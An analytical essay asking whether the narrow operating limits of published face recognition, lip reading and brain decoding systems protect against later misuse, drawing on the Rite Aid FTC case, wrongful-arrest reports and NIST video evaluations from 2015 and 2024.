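# Do the current operating limits of a published AI capability protect against later misuse?

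## The argument that a narrow capability is safe to publish

A common reason for judging that an AI system is safe to publish is that it works only under narrow conditions. Suppose a university team builds a face recogniser that identifies people correctly when they look straight into the camera in good light, but makes mistakes when they turn their heads or the light drops. Somebody asks whether a police force could use it to pick people out of a crowd. The team says no, because people in a crowd do not pose, and publishes it.

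That answer may be true when the team gives it. It may not hold five years later, because other people will read the paper and some of them will want a recogniser that works on turned heads.

The operating range of a system is the set of conditions under which someone has shown it to work, such as distance, pose, the amount of data it needs or the type of subject. Follow-on work is research or engineering, by anyone, that builds on a published result. Range extension is later work that makes a capability work under conditions where it originally failed.

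The recogniser is also dual use. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives two meanings of this term. In export rules, it covers items with both commercial and military applications. Elsewhere, it covers anything that people can use for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The wider meaning suits research better because it includes misuse by civilians, such as stalkers. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as malicious reuse of things that their makers developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes side effects, such as a translation program treating men and women differently.

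### What a publication contains

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list several things a team can publish, from basic insights and detailed results to code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and they argue that each helps different people. The idea alone matters most to highly skilled groups who had almost reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled groups, since a strong team can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model is worth most to people who cannot afford the computing needed to train one. Overall, the people who gain most are those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

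How easily someone can extend a capability beyond its original range depends a lot on what is published. A stalker who downloads the finished portrait recogniser can only use it to recognise portraits, but a laboratory that reads the paper can train the method again on other pictures. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025), which introduces a dataset for image search, says in its risk assessment that someone could take techniques that worked well on the dataset and train them further on faces or number plates to produce a surveillance model. Someone could also use the scripts that gathered the images to gather faces.

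### Four premises

The portrait team's reasoning, once filled in, is the argument from narrow range. It has four premises:

1. The range premise: the published system works only under the stated conditions.
2. The gap premise: the feared misuse needs conditions outside that range.
3. The persistence premise: the capability will not reach those conditions while harm could still follow.
4. The contribution premise: if others do extend the range, this publication will not have helped them much.

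The team stated only the range and gap premises, but the conclusion also requires at least one of the persistence and contribution premises. In symbols, it requires R and G and (P or C).

If the range premise is false, the program already works on crowds. If the gap premise is false, the misuse works with portraits. Either way nobody has to extend anything, and forecasts about range extension are beside the point. (The team might still reply that everybody has such a program already. That could be a good defence, but it makes no use of narrowness.)

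Either the persistence premise or the contribution premise is enough to keep the risk added by publication small. That risk is the chance that crowd recognition arrives in time to do harm if the team publishes, minus the chance that it does so if the team does not publish. If these chances are 2% and 1%, the persistence premise approximately holds, and publication adds one percentage point. If they are 60% and 59%, the persistence premise has failed badly, but publication still adds only one point because crowd recognition would probably have arrived anyway. If they are 60% and 30%, both premises have failed, and publication adds 30 points. Whether even one point is tolerable depends on how bad the harm would be.

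Persistence is the more reassuring premise, because if it holds, nobody watches the crowd. If only contribution holds, somebody may well watch the crowd, and the team can say only that its publication made little difference. That claim depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, which is whether the attacker would have acquired the knowledge without the publication.

### The argument in use

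Computer lip reading, which turns silent video of a speaker into text, provides real examples of this argument. In *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention*, Prajwal, Afouras and Zisserman (2021) reported a system with a word error rate (roughly the share of words that come out wrong) of 22.6% on clips from British television. They considered the risk that someone might use lip reading to eavesdrop through street cameras and called it very low. Their test videos were professional productions with good light and high resolution, and the speakers knew about the camera and mostly faced it. Street cameras record at lower resolution and frame rate and from odd angles, and earlier work had found that lip reading gets much worse under such conditions.

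The argument so far covers the range premise and the gap premise, with some evidence for both. Prajwal and colleagues don't address persistence. They come closest to the contribution premise when they point out that a handful of corporations already have the technology. But they give this as a reason to release their code and trained models to everyone else, and they hope the release will accelerate progress in the field. That hope is hard to reconcile with the contribution premise. If the release speeds up progress in lip reading, it may also speed up progress in lip reading from bad video, and it helps precisely the people who did not have the technology before.

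Makino, Liao and colleagues at Google and DeepMind had made the same case with better numbers in *Recurrent Neural Network Transducer for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2019). They split a collection of YouTube clips by quality and measured their lip reader on each part. It got 37.1% of words wrong on the high-quality clips, where faces were large and near frontal, and 57.0% on the rest. This is direct evidence of an operating limit. They expected "even greater degradation" on street cameras but did not test any.

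Testing a program only on good video doesn't establish the range premise, which is that it works only on good video. *Resolution limits on visual speech recognition* (2017) reports that when researchers lowered the resolution for some simple lip-reading programs, the programs kept working down to about four pixels across the closed lips. Simple programs from 2017 may be a poor guide to later neural networks, but in this case the measured limit was far lower than the field had assumed.

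Other lip-reading papers disagree about whether the current limits will last. *Relaxed Attention for Transformer Models* (2022) makes the usual argument that close, well-lit speakers who know they are being recorded are "very unlikely in a malicious surveillance scenario", so the methods would be of little benefit there. *Jointly Learning Visual and Auditory Speech Representations from Raw Data* (2022) predicts the opposite, that the surveillance problem will probably get worse as street cameras improve. This view seems more careful, because better cameras would make street footage more like the footage that lip-reading software already handles, with no change to the software itself.

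The argument is also common in brain decoding, which reconstructs what people see or hear from recordings of their brain activity. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) credits technical hurdles with providing "a degree of security" against misuse. It also concludes from the weak results of current studies that decoding spontaneous thoughts in real time without consent "will not be possible", which assumes the persistence premise on present-day evidence alone. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) claims only that the methods "presently" depend on a subject who cooperates. By November 2026, one of these limits was already weakening. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of the field, describes the need for hours of a person's own data as a practical safeguard, but adds that newer methods reduce the need, although so far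 only with consenting people who look at real pictures.

The argument also appears outside work on faces and brains. *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026), a paper on planning paths for autonomous systems, states that its method works from aggregate densities rather than by tracking individuals, which "inherently limits its surveillance utility". Only the word "inherently" conveys the premise that this limit will persist.

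It is unclear how many researchers reason this way, but a survey by Kaffee and colleagues of people who work on language software gives some indication. About 32% took no steps against misuse of their work. The most common step among the others, at about 23%, was to choose tasks they believed were not prone to harmful use. One respondent described "niche tasks" that "(hopefully)" would not generalise into something harmful. The percentages are rough because the survey had only 48 complete responses.

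### Operating limits and other protections

An operating limit is something the researchers could not do or did not try to do, whereas a safeguard is something they add on purpose. The same release can have both. *Dynadiff* (Careil, Benchetrit and King, 2025) describes a system from Meta that reconstructs the picture a person is looking at from a brain scan. It notes that decoding gets worse when people imagine a scene instead of seeing one, or count backward to disrupt it. From this operating limit, it concludes that consent is a technical necessity as well as an ethical one. It also announces that, as a safeguard, the released model will automatically blur any human face it reconstructs.

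In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) distinguish safeguards of this sort, such as output filters and leaving material out of the training data, from restrictions on who may use a model. They warn that people with full access to a model can often remove its safeguards. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

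A restriction on access limits who can use a capability without changing the capability itself. Makino and colleagues combined their operating limit with a restriction that allowed only a small group of researchers on the project to use the data and models. A licence is a weaker restriction. The licence for *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* forbids biometric uses, but according to the accompanying text, a determined adversary could ignore it.

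A claim of harmlessness is different again, because it concerns the capability itself and would hold however well the system worked. Claims of harmlessness and of narrow range both came up in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. As Shevlane and Dafoe recount, Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first made a claim of harmlessness, objecting that such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that there were dangers but argued that they favoured openness. Another objection, based on narrow range, was that GPT-2's text was hard to steer and so would be of little use for automating disinformation. Two models released later that year, CTRL and Grover, let the user steer the text with details such as an article's title.

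### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

The claim that a recogniser "does not work" on crowds also needs some care, because recognisers fail in two ways. Biometric systems, which recognise people by bodily traits such as the face, do either verification or identification. Verification checks one claimed identity, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photograph. Identification searches for a person among many enrolled people, known as the gallery. Watching a crowd is identification, and nearly everyone who walks past is absent from the gallery.

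Subjects also differ in how much they cooperate. A cooperative subject knowingly presents their face as instructed. Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, tested programs on non-cooperative subjects, whom a camera observes passively, usually without their knowledge. Their tests did not include evading subjects, who deliberately try to defeat recognition with hats, masks or a lowered head.

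The miss rate (false negative identification rate, or FNIR) is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person. The false alarm rate (false positive identification rate, or FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that wrongly return someone. A recogniser gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. NIST, the US standards institute that runs these tests, explains that an operator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

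Suppose that 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past a face recognition camera, which is about what Grother and colleagues assume for one camera in a transport terminus in one day. A false alarm rate of 1% gives 100 false alarms. If five wanted people also walk past and the miss rate is 20%, the system catches four of them, and only one alarm in 26 is correct. The operator could raise the threshold to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, which leaves ten false alarms, but the miss rate might rise to 40%, and the system would then catch three of the five.

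Gallery size also matters. The best program Grother and colleagues tested, from 2015, missed 20% of enrolled people in a gallery of 480 and 35% in a gallery of 48,000. The threshold was set to allow ten false alarms over about 20 hours of video from a transport terminus.

A system's operating limits therefore depend partly on who is using it. An agency with two officers to check alarms may find that a recogniser raises too many false ones to be useful on a crowd, but an agency willing to stop a hundred innocent people a day can still use the same program.

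## Misuse that needs no wider range

The portrait team relied on the gap premise when they said that people in a crowd do not pose. That premise can fail even if nobody improves the recogniser.

### Compelled cooperation

The portrait recogniser also works on people who cooperate only because they have to. A police officer can order a driver to look into a phone, and an employer can require a face scan from anyone clocking in. Both get much the same picture as a passport office does.

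Police booking photographs are one example, because a person under arrest has to face the camera. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maryland objects to police using these photographs as galleries for face searches. In Baltimore's "zero tolerance" years, police arrested tens of thousands of people a year who were never prosecuted, most of them people of colour. The ACLU of Maryland wants local officials to clarify whether those arrests are still in the databases. Nationally, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* cites a Georgetown University estimate that public databases hold images of 117 million Americans. Driving licences involve a milder compulsion, since many people pose for the photograph because they cannot legally drive without a licence.

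A booking photograph is only one of the two pictures being compared. To find someone in a crowd, the police also need a usable picture from the crowd. But at a checkpoint or in a police station, they control how both pictures are taken, so the search is entirely within the operating range.

An operator can also get some cooperation without giving orders. Grother and colleagues point out that cooperation is "not all-or-nothing", since a video screen near the camera will get people to look towards it.

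Compulsion takes staff and authority, and its targets usually notice it, so it is of little use to a stalker or a secret service. It also works less well with brain decoders, because a person forced into a scanner may still be able to spoil the reading.

### Use outside the working range

The portrait team also assumed that nobody would use a recogniser where it makes many mistakes. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used one from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters as they entered its stores. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against the company.

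According to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid enrolled at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest". When the program matched a customer to one of them, it sent an alert to employees' phones, generally without the score for how close the match was. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

Rite Aid knew what conditions the program needed. Its rules required enrolment pictures with even light on the face, both ears equally visible, no glasses and a neutral expression, and one supplier had warned that an enrolment without a good photograph was "not useful". But employees enrolled blurry frames from store cameras, badly lit pictures and pictures of people looking away, and the company trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

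Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false matches, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. Over one five-day period, a single enrolment set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and it was always "Bad Match".

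Employees acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them and ordered them out. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another case they called the police about a Black woman after the program matched her to a picture of what staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid never tested the program's accuracy, and that an internal presentation in favour of expanding its use listed only one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

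The settlement announced by the FTC bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it uses such systems again, it must tell customers when it enrols them or acts against them. VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reports that Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, which the company said concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC puts the number in the hundreds. Because the case settled, no trial tested either account.

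If the FTC is right, the narrow operating range caused much of the harm. The portrait team used the gap premise to conclude that publication was safe, and that conclusion has to cover careless users as well as malicious ones. The Rite Aid case is therefore relevant even if the company was careless rather than malicious. A defender of the premise could argue that a review of misuse is only about malice, and Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use, which covers malicious reuse, supports this, but a review that narrow would not be enough to conclude that publication was safe.

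Police have made similar mistakes. In November 2023, according to police, a man tried to lure a 12-year-old girl away from her parents at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. CBS News, drawing on a later lawsuit, reports that an officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen with a phone. The sheriff's office ran the photographs through a face search system, which returned a "93% match" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. A 2015 training presentation for the system had warned about off-axis framing and uneven lighting, and Dillon alleges that the photographs had both. Police arrested him in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail before prosecutors later dropped the charges.

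Dillon is one of 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a false facial recognition match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (June 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a count of at least nine as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial*, written for the ACLU in April 2026, lists 14 by name.

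Even the count of 15 is probably too low. The April list omits Jason Vernau of Miami, whose arrest the Washington Post uncovered in an investigation that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, although he later showed that he had not been at the bank. None of these counts gives an error rate, because they cover only the cases that came to light and nobody compares them with the number of searches.

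Searching with a bad picture is sometimes reasonable. Grother and colleagues consider a high false alarm rate acceptable for a search after a bank robbery, because they assume that investigators will put a lot of work into checking the candidates. They say the rate must be very low for live surveillance of a transport terminus. The operating range therefore includes the checking. The Washington Post found that police could probably have ruled out most of the eight people it knew of through basic work such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos.

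The police in Dillon's case did one check, showing a photo line-up to a restaurant employee, who picked Dillon. But as Yu and Wessler explain, a face search returns people who look like the suspect, so the line-up then consists of a lookalike and several people who resemble the suspect less. They attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. If the culprit is not in the gallery, a more accurate program might not help, because it may only find a closer lookalike.

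### Weak results presented as strong

A weak result can also help someone persuade other people. Before the arrest, an officer called Dillon and, by Dillon's account, accused him "over and over again". Dillon remembers wondering how he could prove his innocence when AI had said he was guilty.

Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the 93% was a similarity score. It measured how alike the program rated the two faces, not the chance that they belonged to the same person. If only one stranger in a million scored that high against a given picture, a gallery of ten million people would still contain about ten such strangers.

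Results can also sound stronger each time someone passes them on. Yu and Wessler describe what happened to Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Someone on an email list for police and private investigators ran a picture of a bank fraud suspect through face recognition and sent back Williams's name. A bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that software had identified her, without saying who had run the search or how. To police in two other counties, the investigator wrote only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. Williams spent six months in jail, though she had never been to Maryland.

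According to *Complaint*, by Jason Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2026), a casino in Reno, Nevada, told police that its software had positively identified Killinger as a man it had barred for sleeping there. A police officer arrested Killinger for trespassing. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer says he had made arrests based on such matches up to hundreds of times.

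NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief by civil liberties groups and defence lawyers, contains the clearest allegation of deliberate misuse. A detective had been warned that a face search result was only a lead. According to the brief, he relied on the "identification" to apply for a search warrant and removed every mention of the technology from his affidavit, so the judge could not know how weak the evidence was.

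Courts may limit this practice. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective in his case, who denies wrongdoing. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he reached his conclusion.

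Someone who wants to frighten a suspect or justify a decision already made can use any face recognition program that outputs a name, and it hardly matters whether the name is right. A face match can be more useful for this than an anonymous tip because people tend to believe it. They have heard that face recognition works, and it does work on good photographs. Good results inside the operating range can therefore make bad results outside it more persuasive. An interrogator might bluff in the same way with a brain decoder if the suspect has read only about its successes.

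### Misuse that does need the wider range

For some misuses, the gap premise is correct. Suppose a government wants to follow a few thousand of its critics around a city without their knowledge. It cannot order them to pose, because that would reveal the operation. It gains nothing by exaggerating its results, because it would deceive only itself. It also needs few false alarms. At the earlier example's rate of 100 per camera per day, 1,000 cameras would give its officers 100,000 a day.

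Building a gallery for this is now fairly easy. The company Clearview AI scraped billions of images from the internet without consent and sold searches to law enforcement, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it $33.7 million for this in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's *Clearview AI*. Getting a usable picture of somebody walking past is harder.

Grother and colleagues concluded in 2017 that recognising people filmed without their knowledge with high accuracy required one of the few best programs, a small and carefully maintained gallery, and a site designed for the purpose. Even with a perfect design, they expected to miss people who were looking at their phones or standing behind someone taller. A team that published a portrait recogniser in 2017 could reasonably have said that it could not secretly track people across a city. The persistence premise is that this limit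 would last, but Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, report large gains in accuracy since 2015.

Someone who wants to know what a politician whispered during a televised event can use a lip-reading program that works only on good video, because broadcasters have already supplied it. Eavesdropping through street cameras requires a program that works on bad video.

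### The least performance a misuser needs

The gap premise can be true for one misuse and false for another, so reviewers should test it separately for each. They can name the misuse, say who would commit it, and estimate the minimum performance that person needs. If the published system already performs that well under conditions the person can arrange, the premise is false for that misuse.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, ask whether a system can be of any use for a given harm, how well it works for that purpose, and whether people actually use it that way. They cover general-purpose AI models and leave out systems built for one narrow task, but the same questions apply to a face recogniser. They also note that the likelihood of misuse depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how good the system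 is and how good it has to be for a particular person to misuse it.

The acceptable false alarm rate can differ greatly between people using the same technology. Grother and colleagues list enforcing a restraining order as one use of face recognition. The gallery contains one person, and they give the required false alarm rate as one in a thousand. A violent man could use the same setup to learn when his former partner comes home. He might accept a much higher rate, because he can check each alarm by glancing at the picture.

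The table applies the test to some possible misuses of the portrait recogniser. The entries are rough judgements.

| Misuse | Who would commit it | Least performance needed | Is the portrait recogniser enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping members of a banned group at checkpoints | A police force that can order people to pose | Few misses on posed faces; officers can check alarms | Yes |
| Throwing out suspected shoplifters | A shop chain that pays little for its mistakes | Alerts that employees will act on | Yes, with many false alarms |
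| Pressing a suspect to confess | An officer who has already decided who did it | Any output that looks like an identification | Yes |
| Watching one person's front door | A stalker with a camera | Some correct alarms from a gallery of one | Perhaps, if the person faces the camera |
| Secretly following critics across a city | A government | Few misses and very few false alarms on people who do not pose | No |

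Researchers may well overestimate how well a system must perform to be misused, because they imagine one they would be willing to run themselves. According to the FTC, Rite Aid ran a facial recognition system for about eight years without testing how often it was wrong.

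## Face recognition: from posed portraits to people filmed unawares

In 2001 a government could not have used face recognition to follow its critics around a city. Police forces and airports in the United States tried it on easier tasks, and it failed at those too. According to the persistence premise, such a limit lasts as long as harm could follow. Face recognition is an unusually good test of this premise because US government agencies have measured it since the 1990s, sometimes by running new software on old pictures.

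### Early tests and the Tampa trial

The first of these tests, called FERET, ran from 1994 to 1996. In the largest search, programs had to find a face among 1,196 people. NIST lists only indoor pictures for the experiments in those years, and first lists outdoor ones in 2000.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) evaluated products from ten companies in the summer of 2002. With the threshold set to let in 1% of impostors, the best product accepted 95% of genuine users when both photographs were taken indoors, but only 54% when the second was taken outdoors, even on the same day. In a search among 87 people, a product from Identix ranked the right person first for only 26% of pictures in which the head was turned left or right. The privacy group EPIC quotes Identix as saying that faces angled beyond 35 degrees "do not match well" to frontal ones.

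Finding people on a watch list was hard even with posed pictures. On visa photographs, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best product found 77% of the people on a list of 25 and 56% of those on a list of 3,000.

Meanwhile, in June 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, had begun scanning the faces of people on the street in the nightlife district of Ybor City. The ACLU obtained the operators' logs through a public records request. *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002) reports that the operators recorded 14 alarms over four days in July, all of them false. In two cases the software had matched a person to someone of the opposite sex. The police suspended the system that August.

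The Tampa police gave up face recognition for good after two years. Security Sales & Integration's *Tampa Police Nix Facial Recognition* (2003) reports that the system, which compared passers-by with 30,000 mug shots, had not recognised any wanted people in that time, although the police had switched it off for at least part of those two years.

The Tampa results are limited evidence about the software because operators had to zoom in on each face by hand. On one night in July they captured 457 faces, in a district that drew an estimated 125,000 visitors on a typical Friday. At that rate, even a perfect recogniser would have missed more than 99% of the wanted people who walked past.

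### What the critics made of the failure

The ACLU used results like these to oppose face recognition in airports. It argued that the country would need to weigh the dangers against the benefits if the technology promised much more protection against terrorism, but that this conversation was "beside the point" while the technology was too unreliable to be useful. Jay Stanley told Reason (2002) that "right now" a reliable system was "science fiction". The head of the ACLU of Massachusetts called the technology "a dud" after a trial at Boston's Logan airport also went badly.

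This description of the products on sale was correct. The portrait team relied on the same observation for the opposite purpose. The team concluded that a recogniser that fails on crowds is harmless, while the ACLU concluded that it wastes police time, and neither conclusion holds if the recogniser improves.

Stanley and Steinhardt also predicted that police would abuse the technology, and pointed to officers in Michigan who had used a police database to stalk women and intimidate political opponents. They thought the country should decide on such surveillance after a full debate instead of sliding into it. That view is hard to reconcile with calling the debate irrelevant until the technology works, because police forces may have bought it by then.

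Philip Agre, a professor at UCLA, put more weight on timing. His essay "Your Face Is Not a Bar Code" appeared in the magazine Whole Earth in 2001, according to his publication list at UCLA. In a passage reprinted in Ban the Cams' *Your Face Is Not a Bar Code* (2019), he wrote that the time to consider the question was "now, before the practice becomes entrenched and people start getting hurt". Agre also used the systems' failures in his argument, and the summary of the Hungarian version, Agre (2005), in *Az arcunk nem vonalkód*, covers how poorly they worked as well as the threat to privacy, human dignity and democracy. But his call to decide early doesn't depend on how accurate the systems become, because an early decision does little harm if they never improve and comes in time if they do.

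Brey (2004) sorted the objections into error, function creep (the spread of a system to new purposes) and privacy. A better recogniser reduces error but not the other two problems, which it probably makes worse, since police are more likely to find new purposes for a system that works. By 2009 the subject had moved closer to Brey's division. *Facial Recognition Technology. A Survey of Policy and Implementation Issues* (Introna and Nissenbaum, 2009) combined the technical and social-science literature, and covered how people develop and evaluate the technology and what they use it for.

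### Posed faces improve first

Recognition of posed faces was improving fast by then. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) compared the best results on one set of visa photographs over eight years. With the threshold set to accept one impostor in a thousand, the best program wrongly rejected 20% of pairs of photographs of the same person in 2002, 2.6% in 2006 and 0.3% in 2010. Phillips, Grother and Micheals put the fall in error over about twenty years at a thousandfold for frontal faces in studio-like light.

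None of this showed that the software could recognize people in a crowd. Patrick Marshall quotes Patrick Flynn, a computer scientist who worked on the 2006 test, as saying that the testers had measured only cooperative people in controlled conditions. Flynn called catching terrorists at the border "a very different thing".

### The same footage in 2015 and 2024

NIST's Face in Video Evaluation tested face recognition on people who mostly did not notice the cameras filming them. In December 2015, sixteen companies submitted 36 research prototypes, which NIST ran on 109 hours of video from fixed cameras in a variety of settings. Each program found faces in the video and searched for them in a gallery of up to 48,000 people, who in most tests were enrolled from ordinary portraits.

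The results depended on the place and the program. In a gallery of 480 people, with no threshold, the best program failed to rank the right person first in 1% of searches at a boarding gate and 42% of searches on television-style footage of celebrities. On video from good ceiling cameras, experienced companies' programs had miss rates from 20% to over 90%. Small changes in installation also mattered. With the camera over a queue at a sports arena 2.44 metres up instead of 1.83, one program's miss rate rose from 43% to 63%, while the best program's rose only from 13% to 15%.

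In their 2017 report, Grother and colleagues concluded that error rates for people filmed unawares could approach those for cooperative people only if the pictures became as good as those from passport gates. They called that "a very difficult goal". But they warned that their results left out all progress since December 2015, and they expected better cameras, better design and newer programs to raise accuracy further.

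For the 2024 round, 11 developers submitted 31 programs, and NIST reused the old footage to test them. Hom and colleagues compared the lowest miss rates from the two rounds, using the same galleries and allowing the same number of false alarms.

| Footage | People in gallery | False alarms allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
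| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Video journalism | 935 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

The pictures in this comparison are identical, so the whole difference comes from the software. Normally it is hard to tell why a surveillance system works better than its predecessor, because the buyer has changed the cameras, lighting and software together. The comparison is especially relevant to publication because researchers publish software and the methods behind it.

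Fixed footage also shows how much of a limit came from the pictures rather than the software. The best program of 2015 missed 35% of enrolled people on the concourse, while a program of 2024 missed only 5% in the same video. So for at least 30 of those 35 percentage points, the video contained enough information, but the software of 2015 could not use it. The luggage footage came from webcams at awkward angles and low resolution, which Grother and colleagues thought typical of banks and convenience stores. The best miss rate in that same footage fell further, from 45% to roughly zero.

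The comparison leaves out a good deal:

- The 2024 round, like the first, left out people who try to evade recognition.
- The samples are small. The arena and concourse tests used 50 actors each. The gate test used 250, so a single miss among them would still round to 0.00.
- The figures are for the best program on each set of footage. A police force may buy a worse one.
- The arena result allowed 200 false alarms, which somebody would have to check.
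- The video journalism set consists of celebrities, whose photographs are all over the internet. Some programs may have met the same faces in training, although this is also the set on which the best program still misses 20%.

The table also leaves out better cameras, which means that it understates how much easier the task has become for someone who can replace the equipment. (The 2024 round included new long-range and drone footage as well, which is a separate problem.)

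NIST does not seem to have published its full report on the 2024 round. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) scheduled it for around the start of 2025, and Hom and colleagues moved the date to mid-2025, but the evaluation's web page still did not list it as of May 2026. The figures above come from slides that Hom and colleagues presented in April 2025, which give few details about individual programs.

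To produce the 2024 column, NIST took video in which a program had failed to recognise people and searched it again years later. Anyone who keeps surveillance footage can do the same. A person who walked through a station in 2015 was fairly safe from recognition that day, but if the operator kept the recording, that protection lasted only until the software improved. This complicates the persistence premise, because the period "while harm could still follow" can be much longer than the period in which the footage was new.

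### How the limit gave way

Older programs relied largely on features that engineers had chosen. Stanley and Steinhardt write that the kind of program used in Tampa takes measurements of a face, such as how far apart the eyes are, how long the nose is and how the jaw is angled. Such measurements change when the head turns. At 35 degrees, the distance between the eyes looks about 18% shorter (the cosine of 35° is 0.82), while the length of the nose hardly changes. Two people facing the camera may well differ by less than 18% in the distance between their eyes.

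Phillips and colleagues also tested a remedy, a "morphable model" that takes a picture of a face seen from the side and estimates how it would look from the front. Correcting pictures this way raised the Identix product's success on heads turned left or right from 26% to 84%, even though the companies had not known that the test would include such pictures. The 2002 report that documented the limit on turned heads therefore also contained a partial way around it.

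The remedy that won was more general. It had several parts.

The first was a different kind of program, the convolutional neural network. It passes a picture through many layers of small filters. Each filter slides across the whole picture and responds to one pattern wherever it appears. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones combine these into larger parts of a face. The patterns are learned in training, which sets the numbers in the filters, rather than chosen by an engineer. At the end, the network turns the face into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The program treats this list like a position on a map and judges how alike two faces are by the distance between their positions.

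The second part was training that pulls pictures of one person together and pushes pictures of different people apart. One common version uses three pictures at a time: a picture A of some person, another picture P of the same person, and a picture N of somebody else. If d is the distance between two positions and m is a safety margin, the penalty is

max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m).

Suppose A shows Ann from the front, P shows Ann from the side, and N shows Beth from the front. An untrained network may find the two frontal pictures more alike, with d(A, P) = 0.9 and d(A, N) = 0.6. With a margin of 0.2 the penalty is 0.5, and the training procedure adjusts the filters slightly to reduce it. After millions of such adjustments, the distances might be 0.4 and 0.8, and the penalty is zero. Ann's two pictures are now closer to each other than either needs to be to Beth's for the program to tell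 the women apart. (Other versions train the network to sort each picture under the right name, with much the same effect.)

The network learns to ignore whatever tends to differ between pictures of the same person, such as pose, light, expression or a new haircut, without needing labels for these differences. This ability carries over to people who were not in the training pictures, so an operator can enrol a stranger from a single photograph.

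So the training pictures largely determine the operating range. If every picture of Ann is a passport photograph, the pictures don't teach the network that her profile is also Ann. The third part was therefore a supply of labelled pictures showing the same people under many different conditions. Earlier tests had relied on collections that took years to make. The indoor and outdoor photographs in the 2002 test, for example, came from three sites over more than three years. Then people began to post photographs of each other at parties and on beaches, and to label who was in them. Lynch (2012) told a US Senate committee that Facebook's users were uploading more than 300 million photographs a day, and that Face.com, the company behind Facebook's recognition tools, had indexed 31 billion face images.

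In 2017, Grother and colleagues also credited the surge in face recognition research to convolutional networks and to labelled photographs from social media, which they traced to digital cameras, smartphones and the internet. But they doubted that the networks would suit surveillance. They asked whether networks could beat older methods at very low false alarm rates, at least on posed portraits, and whether buyers could use them without retraining.

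Their doubt had a basis, because most academic papers tested programs only on people who were in the gallery and so never measured false alarms. In the 2015 round, the best program missed 26% of people on the concourse when it could return its best guess, and 35% when it had to keep false alarms down to ten. So programs were limited on crowds partly because many researchers had not been working on them. This may also explain why Schneier wrote in the same period, in *The Era Of Automatic Facial Recognition And Surveillance Is Here*, that a computer was "now as good as a person", which was probably true for some photographs.

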